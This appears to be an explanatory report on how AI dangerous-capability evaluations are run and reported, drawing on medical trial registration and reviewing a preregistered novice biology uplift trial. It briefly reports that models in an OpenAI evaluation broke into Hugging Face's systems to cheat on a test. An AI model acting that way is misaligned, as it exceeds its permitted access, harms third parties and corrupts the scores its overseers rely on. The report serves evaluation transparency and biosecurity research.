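Differences in set-up can matter far more than random variation. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning. Analytics Vidhya's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score depended on an expensive set-up that kept information from one step to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, measured scores of 17% to 63% using an ordinary connection to the model, depending on how much reasoning it allowed. These results describe different ways of using the model, so a report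 should list them separately instead of averaging them.

SecureBio tested the biological safeguards of several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI supplied. One test asks a model to help get a dangerous genetic sequence past DNA suppliers' screening. With the separate filters for biological content switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which sent an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request before and after the update.

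OpenAI could accurately have told the public that the model refused 100% of these requests. That figure would have been relevant to ordinary users, who get the production safeguards, but it would have hidden that the filters provided almost all the protection in the first version. SecureBio points out that attackers may get around filters and that a company may switch them off for trusted customers.

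On SecureBio's virology test, by contrast, the four versions scored between about 59% and 62%, while human experts scored 21.6%, so it hardly mattered which version's score a report used. Readers can tell whether the choice of version matters only if someone publishes scores for more than one.

A company can also choose how to score refusals. On the 60-question test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% or 90%, depending on how OpenAI counted them. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its virology scores, and the same rule here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. A company that chose its rule after seeing the answers could put the model on either side of the 80% threshold.

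### Spoiled runs and an unknown total

It can be right to leave a run out of a score, for example if a server failed halfway through or the testers gave the model the wrong tools. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had configured the earlier evaluations incorrectly. It noted this correction in the change log too. A change log is most useful if it keeps the old score beside the new one, so that readers can see how much the error changed the result.

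Exclusions become a problem when they depend on the score. In the five-run example, leaving out the 48% run raises the average to 57%, and leaving out the 62% run lowers it to 53%. Staff may look harder for a technical fault in a run that surprised them, and they will often find one if they look hard enough. The safest course is to write down in advance what counts as a spoiled run. A report should then give the number of runs the company started, finished and excluded, the reason for each exclusion, and the score with and without the excluded runs.

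When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1, which had no system card, it disclosed how missing results could affect the model's score on a coding benchmark. The model solved 54.6% of the problems counted, but 23 of the 500 were left out because their solutions could not run on OpenAI's computers. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. In a dangerous-capability test, the cautious approach is to count them as solved, because they might have been. That would raise the score to 56.7%. Publishing both limits takes one sentence and lets readers see whether the exclusions could have changed the conclusion.

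Developers also need to explain the number of runs. Anthropic averaged its scores on the same coding benchmark over 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. These changes may have good practical reasons, and more runs usually give a more reliable average. But readers who see only "averaged over five runs" can't tell whether the company planned five runs or planned ten and lost five.

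A run with invalid scores can also be the most important event in a test. In an OpenAI evaluation, models broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their scores therefore did not measure the skill OpenAI meant to test, and it would be right to exclude them. But omitting the run entirely would hide a successful attack on another company.

Nobody outside the companies can count the tests they have run. A system card lists results, and SecureBio can list its own tests, but neither list includes an evaluation that a company ran privately and then dropped. Evaluation Cards can flag missing details only in published results. The public knows of two tests of GPT-6.1 Astra that went badly, but not how many OpenAI ran. Outsiders would know the total if companies had to register each test before starting it, as medicine came to require for clinical trials after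 drug companies left unfavourable trials unpublished.

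## How medicine made companies register trials and report results

To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials of the drug, including failed ones. The agency also receives the plan for each trial before it starts. It therefore has a complete list of these trials, which nobody has for AI tests, and researchers have used it to find out which results never reached the public.

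### What the journals left out

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and searched the journals for the same trials.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
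|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full set of trials. Turner's group could not tell how much of this came from companies not submitting papers and how much from editors rejecting them.

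The 11 trials in the third column show why a useful register has to record what each trial set out to measure as well as the fact that it took place. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including these 74. Ten negative trials were reported as positive because the papers left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Only the FDA's reviews revealed this.

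### The journal editors' rule

In 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) also describes criticism of Merck and Pfizer for withholding evidence that painkillers such as Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease. The American government had run a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000, but registration was largely voluntary and most trials weren't in it.

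That September the editors of 11 medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a joint rule. *Clinical Trial Registration*, by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), explains that they would not consider a paper on any trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 unless the researchers had registered the trial by the time enrolment began. The entry had to give the hypothesis, the treatments, the main and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients, the key dates and the source of funding. The register had to be free to the public, searchable and run by a nonprofit body that checked the entries.

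The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but the companies needed to publish in the journals to persuade doctors. In 2005 the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months, according to a follow-up to the antidepressant study by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022).

Some companies registered their trials but left out basic details. In *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), the editors complained of entries that gave "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. They adopted a standard form with 20 fields and warned that they would treat uninformative entries as missing. Turner and colleagues report that many journals that officially support the policy still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all.

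### What changed after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

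Researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data, which probably explains more of the drop than missing trials do. Missing trials can't explain much of it, because nearly all trials of this size get published. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If researchers had been free to present that as the main result, 48% to 56% of the later trials would have looked positive, depending on how many of the 2 successful trials were among the 12. That is close to the 57% of the earlier period.

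Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Every registered trial in their sample came after every unregistered one, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. They found other explanations less likely. For example, about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo for comparison, so the newer treatments were not generally tested against stronger alternatives.

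*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that the main result significantly favoured the treatment in only 33 of 120 very large trials (28%). That rate is much lower than in the earlier heart trials and much higher than in the later ones, so both periods may have been unusual.

The follow-up on antidepressants also found that reporting had improved. For four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journal articles still exaggerated the drugs' effect, but by about half as much. Turner and colleagues think registration and the laws that followed probably played a major part, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own.

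Their list of the newer trials gives a public registration number for 22 of the 30, and all 22 were published, although two appeared only in a combined paper that made them look positive. Six of the eight trials without a number went unpublished. This fits the idea that it is harder to withhold a trial's results when people know about the trial. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so a single company's decision could account for most of the pattern.

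### A law with unused fines

In 2007 Congress made it compulsory to register many trials and report their results. Companies and universities must post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the duty covers good and bad results and applies even if the product never reaches the market. Detailed rules allowing the FDA to fine an offender more than $10,000 a day did not take effect until 2017.

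Compliance with the reporting law was poor. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors, the organisations legally responsible for the trials, had reported 41% on time and 64% at all. Companies did better than universities, and the US government did worst, reporting 31% of its own trials on time. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that it had imposed any.

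The FDA began to press harder for missing results in 2026. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register, and on March 30 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers (FDA, 2026). McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, had followed up with a formal notice only eight times and had fined nobody. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (2026) reports. European regulators have also started to enforce their own rules on results, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

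An independent tracking tool gives a lower figure, 21.5%, for the share of missing results. The campaign group TranspariMED cites this figure in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026) and blames the bad drafting of the law. The FDA has to search the files on each trial to decide whether the law applies, which makes enforcement slow.

Both estimates are better than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019. The comparison is rough because the methods differ and sponsors have had longer to post old results, but reporting seems to have improved even though no sponsor has been fined. Publicity may have helped. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by the Bennett Institute at Oxford University, names each overdue trial and ranks the sponsors, which is possible because the register shows which results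 are due.

Companies responded quickly to the journals because they wanted publication and the journals could refuse it. The law covered far more results, but for years sponsors could ignore it with little consequence. A scheme for AI would work best with a public list and someone who can turn away companies that aren't on it.

### A specimen registration for an AI test

Drug companies usually hope a trial will find an effect, but an AI company testing a model for dangerous capabilities usually has more to gain from finding none. A small or half-hearted test can easily miss a capability, so an AI registration has to specify how large the test will be and how much effort will go into it, and the company should have to show that the capability is absent.

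AI tests are also very easy to repeat with small changes. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the model, the prompt and other reasonable choices. A researcher could have published any one of these results while describing the method truthfully.

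The table shows how a company might register a test of whether its next model can solve problems in virology experiments. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The first model that the company finishes training after the registration date and considers for release or wide internal use. If the company trains it further, it repeats the test. |
| Earlier work | Staff tried 12 prompts on the previous model. They have not used any of the test questions. |
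| Elicitation budget | 200 staff hours on 60 separate practice questions, a version of the model without refusals, web search, and up to $20 of computing per question |
| Number of items | 300 unpublished questions, three on each of 100 laboratory protocols |
| Baseline | 30 virologists with web search, 20 minutes per question and a bonus for correct answers. They averaged 40%. |
| Primary outcome | Share of questions answered correctly, averaged over all runs, with any refusals counted as correct |
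| Threshold for concern | The company will assume that the model has the capability unless the upper end of the 95% interval, adjusted for related questions, is below 40%. |
| Exclusions | Only questions on which the server fails three times. The company reports the score with these counted as correct and as wrong. |
| Stopping rule | Five complete runs, whatever the scores |
| Publication date | The day of release, or June 30, 2027 if that is earlier, even if the company shelves the model or never runs the test |

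A model can score higher and still meet the threshold if the test is larger. By the simple formula for a benchmark's margin of error, a model would need to score below about 35% to pass if the 300 questions were independent, and below about 31% if it always got the three questions on each protocol all right or all wrong. On a 33-question test, it would need to score below about 25%.

Once the publication date passes, anyone can see that a result is missing, even if the model was shelved, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. For an uplift trial, the company would register the number of people in each group instead of the number of questions, and the group without AI would be the baseline.

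Outside researchers have preregistered experiments on commercial models, including a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. AI has no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov to search, so it is harder to find out whether any developer has preregistered a test of its own model's dangerous capabilities.

### Who could require registration

Conferences and journals have less power over AI companies than medical journals have over drug companies, because AI companies publish their model reports on their own websites. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues did not require preregistration and argues that they should. Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funding agencies to make preregistration standard for experiments with AI agents. Such rules would mainly affect universities and nonprofits, but these organisations design many of the tests that companies use, and they could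 register those designs too. A checklist from Reuel and colleagues includes whether a test's developers published a dated plan before building it, with their rules for choosing and excluding tasks.

The owners of private benchmarks are in a better position to require registration. A company that wants to use a respected set of virology questions needs the owner's permission, and the owner could grant it only to companies that register each test and publish the result. If the owner also ran the questions on its own computers, it would know how many times the company had taken the test. None of this needs a new law. But the owner may depend on the company's fees, and the company can always write its own questions. Benchmark owners could act together, as the medical editors did to stop companies from taking a paper from one leading journal to another.

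Governments could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had registered its safety tests. Drug regulation has a similar condition. McDermott explains that a company applying to market a product has to certify that it has met the registration and reporting rules. A government's influence as a buyer depends on how much the company wants the contract and whether the government is prepared to do without the model.

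Only a regulator could require a company that sells nothing to the government and writes all its own tests to register those tests and report the results. The regulator would need a rule that is easy to apply, such as one covering every dangerous-capability test on a model trained with more than a stated amount of computing. Officials could tell whether a test was covered much more easily than under a definition that required them to study each one. The regulator would also need to penalize violations, at least occasionally.

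### Objections to registering AI tests

Much safety testing is exploratory. Red-teamers don't know what they will find, and a detailed plan could stop them from following up a surprise. The medical editors had a similar concern, so they exempted the earliest trials, which mainly look for toxicity or study how the body handles a drug, from registration. For trials meant to investigate the biology of a disease or prepare for a larger trial, each editor would decide case by case whether to consider an unregistered trial, and the researchers had to justify not registering it. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to label each analysis in advance as confirmatory, meaning that it tests a stated hypothesis, or exploratory.

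Labels alone would leave a loophole, since a company could call every test exploratory. It would help if unregistered tests could raise a company's estimate of the risk but never lower it. A red-teamer who gets a model to break into a well-defended system has shown that the model can do it, whether or not anyone registered the attempt. A failed attempt may mean that the model is incapable or that the red-teamer gave up too soon. Staff could still explore freely, and only tests used to support reassuring claims would need to be registered.

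Researchers can also set limits on development work without a complete plan. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, the researchers capped the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. They also ruled out tuning a later version on the final test data and then using the same data as new confirmation.

Models change so often that a plan for a particular version may be out of date before the test begins. A company can instead register a rule for choosing the model. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tried this for research in which a language model labels data. Researchers can often get the answer they want from such a model by rewording the prompt. Under the proposed protocol, researchers register the prompt, the settings and a description of eligible models,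 then use the first eligible model released afterwards.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with known answers. In one, models had to find AI-written reviews among scientific peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. Across 20 models, a set-up that had produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next in about 73% of cases. They preregistered this study too. Seven set-ups had produced a false finding on the last model before the registration, and six of them did not produce one on the first eligible model released after it.

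AI developers could not copy the protocol exactly, because they can use their own models long before release. They would have to register before training ends, which is why the specimen counts from that point. The protocol works because a prompt tuned to one model often doesn't suit the next, but this is a drawback in tests of dangerous capabilities. A prompt that got the best out of last year's model may get much less out of this year's, so a company that had to keep using it could miss a real danger. Thomas and colleagues found that their protocol detected true effects about as well as repeating the measurement on the same model, but their tasks involved labelling text, which needs far less elicitation than planning an experiment or a cyberattack. The specimen avoids the problem of outdated prompts by fixing the budget and the practice questions but letting staff choose the prompts.

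With a rule like this, the company can write one protocol and apply it to each new model, adding a line to the register with the model's name, the date and any departures from the plan. When a test becomes too easy, the company can register a new version for future models, and the old one stays on the record. Reusing the protocol reduces the paperwork just before a release, when staff may have only days for testing. *Reproducibility* cites research in which scientists found that preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, though they recommended it overall.

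Companies may also fear that a public protocol will reveal too much. The editors expected drug companies to object that registration would show competitors their research plans. They replied that greater public confidence would make up for this, a value judgment that a company might not share. But the specimen reveals little. It contains no questions, pathogens or prompts, so it would not help an attacker or contaminate a later model's training data. Competitors would learn roughly how much the company spends on the test. The company could use a code name for a new model, just as the medical form accepted a serial number for a drug that was not yet on sale.

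A company might write "biology test" in every field, as drug companies wrote "investigational drug", so whoever runs the register has to be able to reject vague entries. If even the subject of a test is too sensitive to publish, the company could file the full plan with a trusted outsider, as McCaslin and colleagues allow. The public register would still need to show that the plan exists and when the result is due, or nobody would notice if the result never came out.

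## A preregistered laboratory trial and the reanalysis of its records

The research nonprofit Active Site, then called Panoplia Laboratories, publicly registered its plan before testing whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that people with AI were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than people with only the internet. In November other researchers reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many of the people with AI had gone wrong earlier in the work than the published results implied.

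### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 153 people worked four hours a day, five days a week, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though about half came from biological fields.

After all participants had taken a four-hour course in using language models, Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and got new models such as GPT-5 as they came out. Filters blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only group. Four of the 76 later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

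The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used harmless stand-ins throughout, including a virus that can't reproduce by itself, and kept the tasks separate so that nobody's work would combine to produce a dangerous organism. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included some they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

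The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

### What Active Site fixed in advance

Active Site registered the protocol on AsPredicted, a website that keeps dated research plans, before participants began work. It registered a more detailed analysis plan there after the trial started but before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which group. A plan made that late gives somewhat less protection, because staff may already know how many people are succeeding overall. But they can't choose a method that favours one group if they don't know which results belong to it.

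An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public program and random numbers from the Randomness Beacon, a service run by NIST, the US government's standards agency. Active Site had registered in advance the times from which the program would take its numbers, so nobody could draw several allocations and keep the one they preferred. Anyone with the list of participants could rerun the program to check the allocation.

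Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people scoring their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code. Two couriers, who were not involved in the scoring or analysis, collected the samples and mixed the two groups together before testing. Most of the scoring was also fairly objective because it relied on instruments, whereas the trials OpenAI and Anthropic ran relied on experts' opinions of written plans.

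Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, the medical checklist for reporting randomised trials. They account for all 153 people, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counts those 25 as not completing the tasks, which prevents a group from looking better because its weaker members gave up.

An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the study and authorised publication. If the board had blocked the paper, the public could still have learned from the registration that the trial existed and what it was meant to measure.

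The trial's registration is more valuable because funders and AI companies were involved in the trial. Two of the funders, the charity Sentinel Bio and the AI companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board, and so had a say in whether the results came out. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over the design or how the team ran the trial. They also thank staff at six AI companies for help with design and operations.

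### The changes it disclosed

| Change | When Active Site made it |
|---|---|
| An easier pass mark in the pipetting task, so that more people could move on | Day 2 |
| A lower required amount of DNA in the assembly task | Before anyone submitted a sample |
| A success threshold for virus production one fifth as high as the original | After the trial, before unblinding |
| Fisher's exact test in place of a z-test, which is unreliable when few people succeed | In the analysis plan, before unblinding |

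The lower threshold for virus production matters most, because that task is part of the main outcome. Hong and colleagues explain that the original threshold was unrealistic because participants had received only small amounts of one material. They based the new threshold on what their own staff could achieve. This reason is sensible, and because they were still blinded, they could not have known which group the change would benefit. They do not report how many participants would have passed under the original threshold, though anyone with the measurements could count them in a few minutes.

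### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The analysis plan listed success at each task as a secondary outcome. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), producing virus (18% against 12%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%), and slightly less often at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came close (p = 0.059).

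Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it. A press release could have led with that difference (p = 0.025), but the plan had made the analysis of all 153 people primary and this one a supporting check, so readers know to give this one less weight. The plan also ruled out a correction for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that each task tests a different skill. That choice is open to dispute, since 0.025 would not survive a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes, but Active Site made it before seeing the results.

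Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group reached each step in 21 of the 22 cases, the exception being the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently.) This is weaker evidence of a small benefit than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. If a few more people in one group start a task, that can put their group ahead at every step.

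The result also depends on the choice of steps. At the preregistered halfway mark for producing virus, the internet group was slightly ahead, 13.2% to 13.0%. The 22-step analysis uses a lower mark at that point, and the AI group leads on that measure.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right.) For completing the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They label the analysis post hoc, and it is probably the best single summary of the trial. But the model's precision comes partly from the assumption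 that the tasks have something in common, so we can't learn much from it about a task on which AI is unusually helpful or harmful.

### Why the trial had too little power

Active Site chose the trial's size by simulating results with success rates from pilot work. On two of the three core tasks, the actual success rates were far lower than the simulated ones.

| Task | Internet, planned | Internet, actual | AI, planned | AI, actual |
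|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

With a one-sided test at the 5% level and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

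where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with AI. The planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4% give about 72 people, close to the 75 that Active Site aimed for. But to detect a doubling from the actual internet rate of 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed nearly 350 in each group.

Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 people (17%) in the AI group would have had to succeed for the result to be significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a smaller one that would still worry a biosecurity official.

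A larger trial would cost more, but finding staff may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. That total falls between METR's figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Staff were harder to find than money for this trial, which took four people more than a year, including time to design and pilot the tasks and get ethical approval.

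Timing is harder still, because an eight-week trial can't fit into the short gap between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared. METR therefore proposes running trials of several models together about twice a year and using the results to check whether the faster benchmarks are accurate. This would suit a model whose safeguards the company can still tighten after release, but not one that anyone can download and keep.

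### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, while the trial was under way and no results were available, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

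| | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

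The records show that most of the forecasters had expected a substantial effect, which makes it harder to claim in hindsight that everyone knew a chatbot couldn't teach someone laboratory work. Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

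They also predicted that if someone repeated the trial with newer models, about 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These numbers are modest for a technology that was improving so quickly, and they make most sense if the main obstacle is something a better model wouldn't fix.

### Knowledge, hands or the wrong advice

That obstacle might be tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Several of the trial's findings fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group became less confident in the models' usefulness between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

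A trial conducted entirely on computers gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. However, novices without AI had a low success rate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives it as 5%, compared with 17% for novices with AI. Those rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model.

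*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, discusses the two trials together. In the computer-based trial, the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them, so people were losing some of the benefit even on tasks that involved no laboratory work. This is a reason to doubt the obvious way to reconcile the two trials, which is that AI helps people with the thinking but not with the handiwork.

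*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small hands-on pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were given a three-day task in bacterial genetics. On the first attempt, 3 of the 5 with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with 1 of the 5 without it. The ratio of success rates is 3, with an approximate interval of 0.5 to 20. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

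Romero-Severson and colleagues think that trials like this will rarely be large enough for significance tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail how people use the model and where they fail. In an early version of their study, for example, a model with vision and speech repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on machines that had none, an error that a success rate would not have revealed.

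Their paper also shows, in a small way, why the records are worth publishing. It reports that three people in the control group had succeeded after a second attempt, but also that one succeeded the first time and one more the second time, which makes two. A ten-row table of the results would show which count is right.

### What the notebooks showed

Active Site had the detailed records that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, including conversations with the models, search histories and laboratory notebooks. METR had noted that using them is difficult because someone has to go through hundreds of pages to notice where a model gave bad advice.

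In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) did this for part of the DNA-assembly task. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so a language model ought to be most useful here.

By Active Site's coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which made it look as though most had failed in the lab work.

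The problem was that many people had asked for several pieces of DNA at once, and they were counted as correct if the right ones were somewhere in the request. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong ones, including the four whom Active Site had already marked as wrong. Another four had used the right pieces but a method that could not work.

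| AI group | Active Site's coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a workable method | – | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who seemed ready for the hands-on work | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 were attempting something that could not have worked, regardless of their skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models frequently gave wrong advice and handled poorly written questions badly. Hong and colleagues had earlier reported that models often produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials. The reanalysis shows that mistakes at this stage were far more common than the coded results suggested.

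### How this changes the null result

Recoding an intermediate step cannot change the trial's main result, which is that four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. It does change how long anyone should expect that result to hold. If novices failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, a better chatbot might not help them much, and the trial would be reassuring for years. If many failed because the model's instructions specified the wrong DNA, the trial is reassuring only until a model specifies the right DNA.

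Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. As a rough guide to the possible effect, if all 60 people had entered the laboratory with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group.

This scenario is optimistic. The 41% comes from only 29 people, with a Wilson interval of 26% to 59%. People who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful or more able than the others, who might have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the others would have failed anyway, so they say the rate "could be as high as" 41%.

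Judging people by their last attempt may raise the figure further. Someone who started with the right DNA, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong DNA would count as having chosen badly. The notebooks could show how often this happened.

The most important gap in the published recoding is that it covers only people with AI, while a null result is about the difference between two groups. Fourteen people in the internet group completed the task. If their notebooks contain as many wrong choices, the models were no worse than a web search at this step, though still much less useful than they should have been. If the internet group made fewer wrong choices, the models' bad advice may have cancelled a benefit at other steps. Recoding the internet group is the obvious next task. It would also test Active Site's finding that the AI group was ahead on nearly every step, since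 requesting the correct materials is one of those steps.

Some of the people who made the 27 wrong choices may have ignored good advice from a model or never asked for any, so 27 is not a count of people whom a model misled. Separating these cases requires matching each notebook to its owner's conversations.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of the same general kind of work, also qualifies the claim about newer models. It found in October that the best system it tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. On 50 tasks that involved developing a full protocol, GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the time and left 14 tasks unsolved even with ten attempts at each. Most failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would have caught, and few came from a lack of basic knowledge. These results are compatible with the reanalysis, because picking pieces from a short list is much easier than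 planning a whole experiment. But they suggest that a novice in 2026 could get past the step that stopped so many people in 2025 and then run into the model's next mistake.

The forecasters revised their estimates without knowing any of this. Anyone who lowered their estimate of the risk because the trial seemed to show that hands-on skill was the barrier now has less reason to think the risk is lower.

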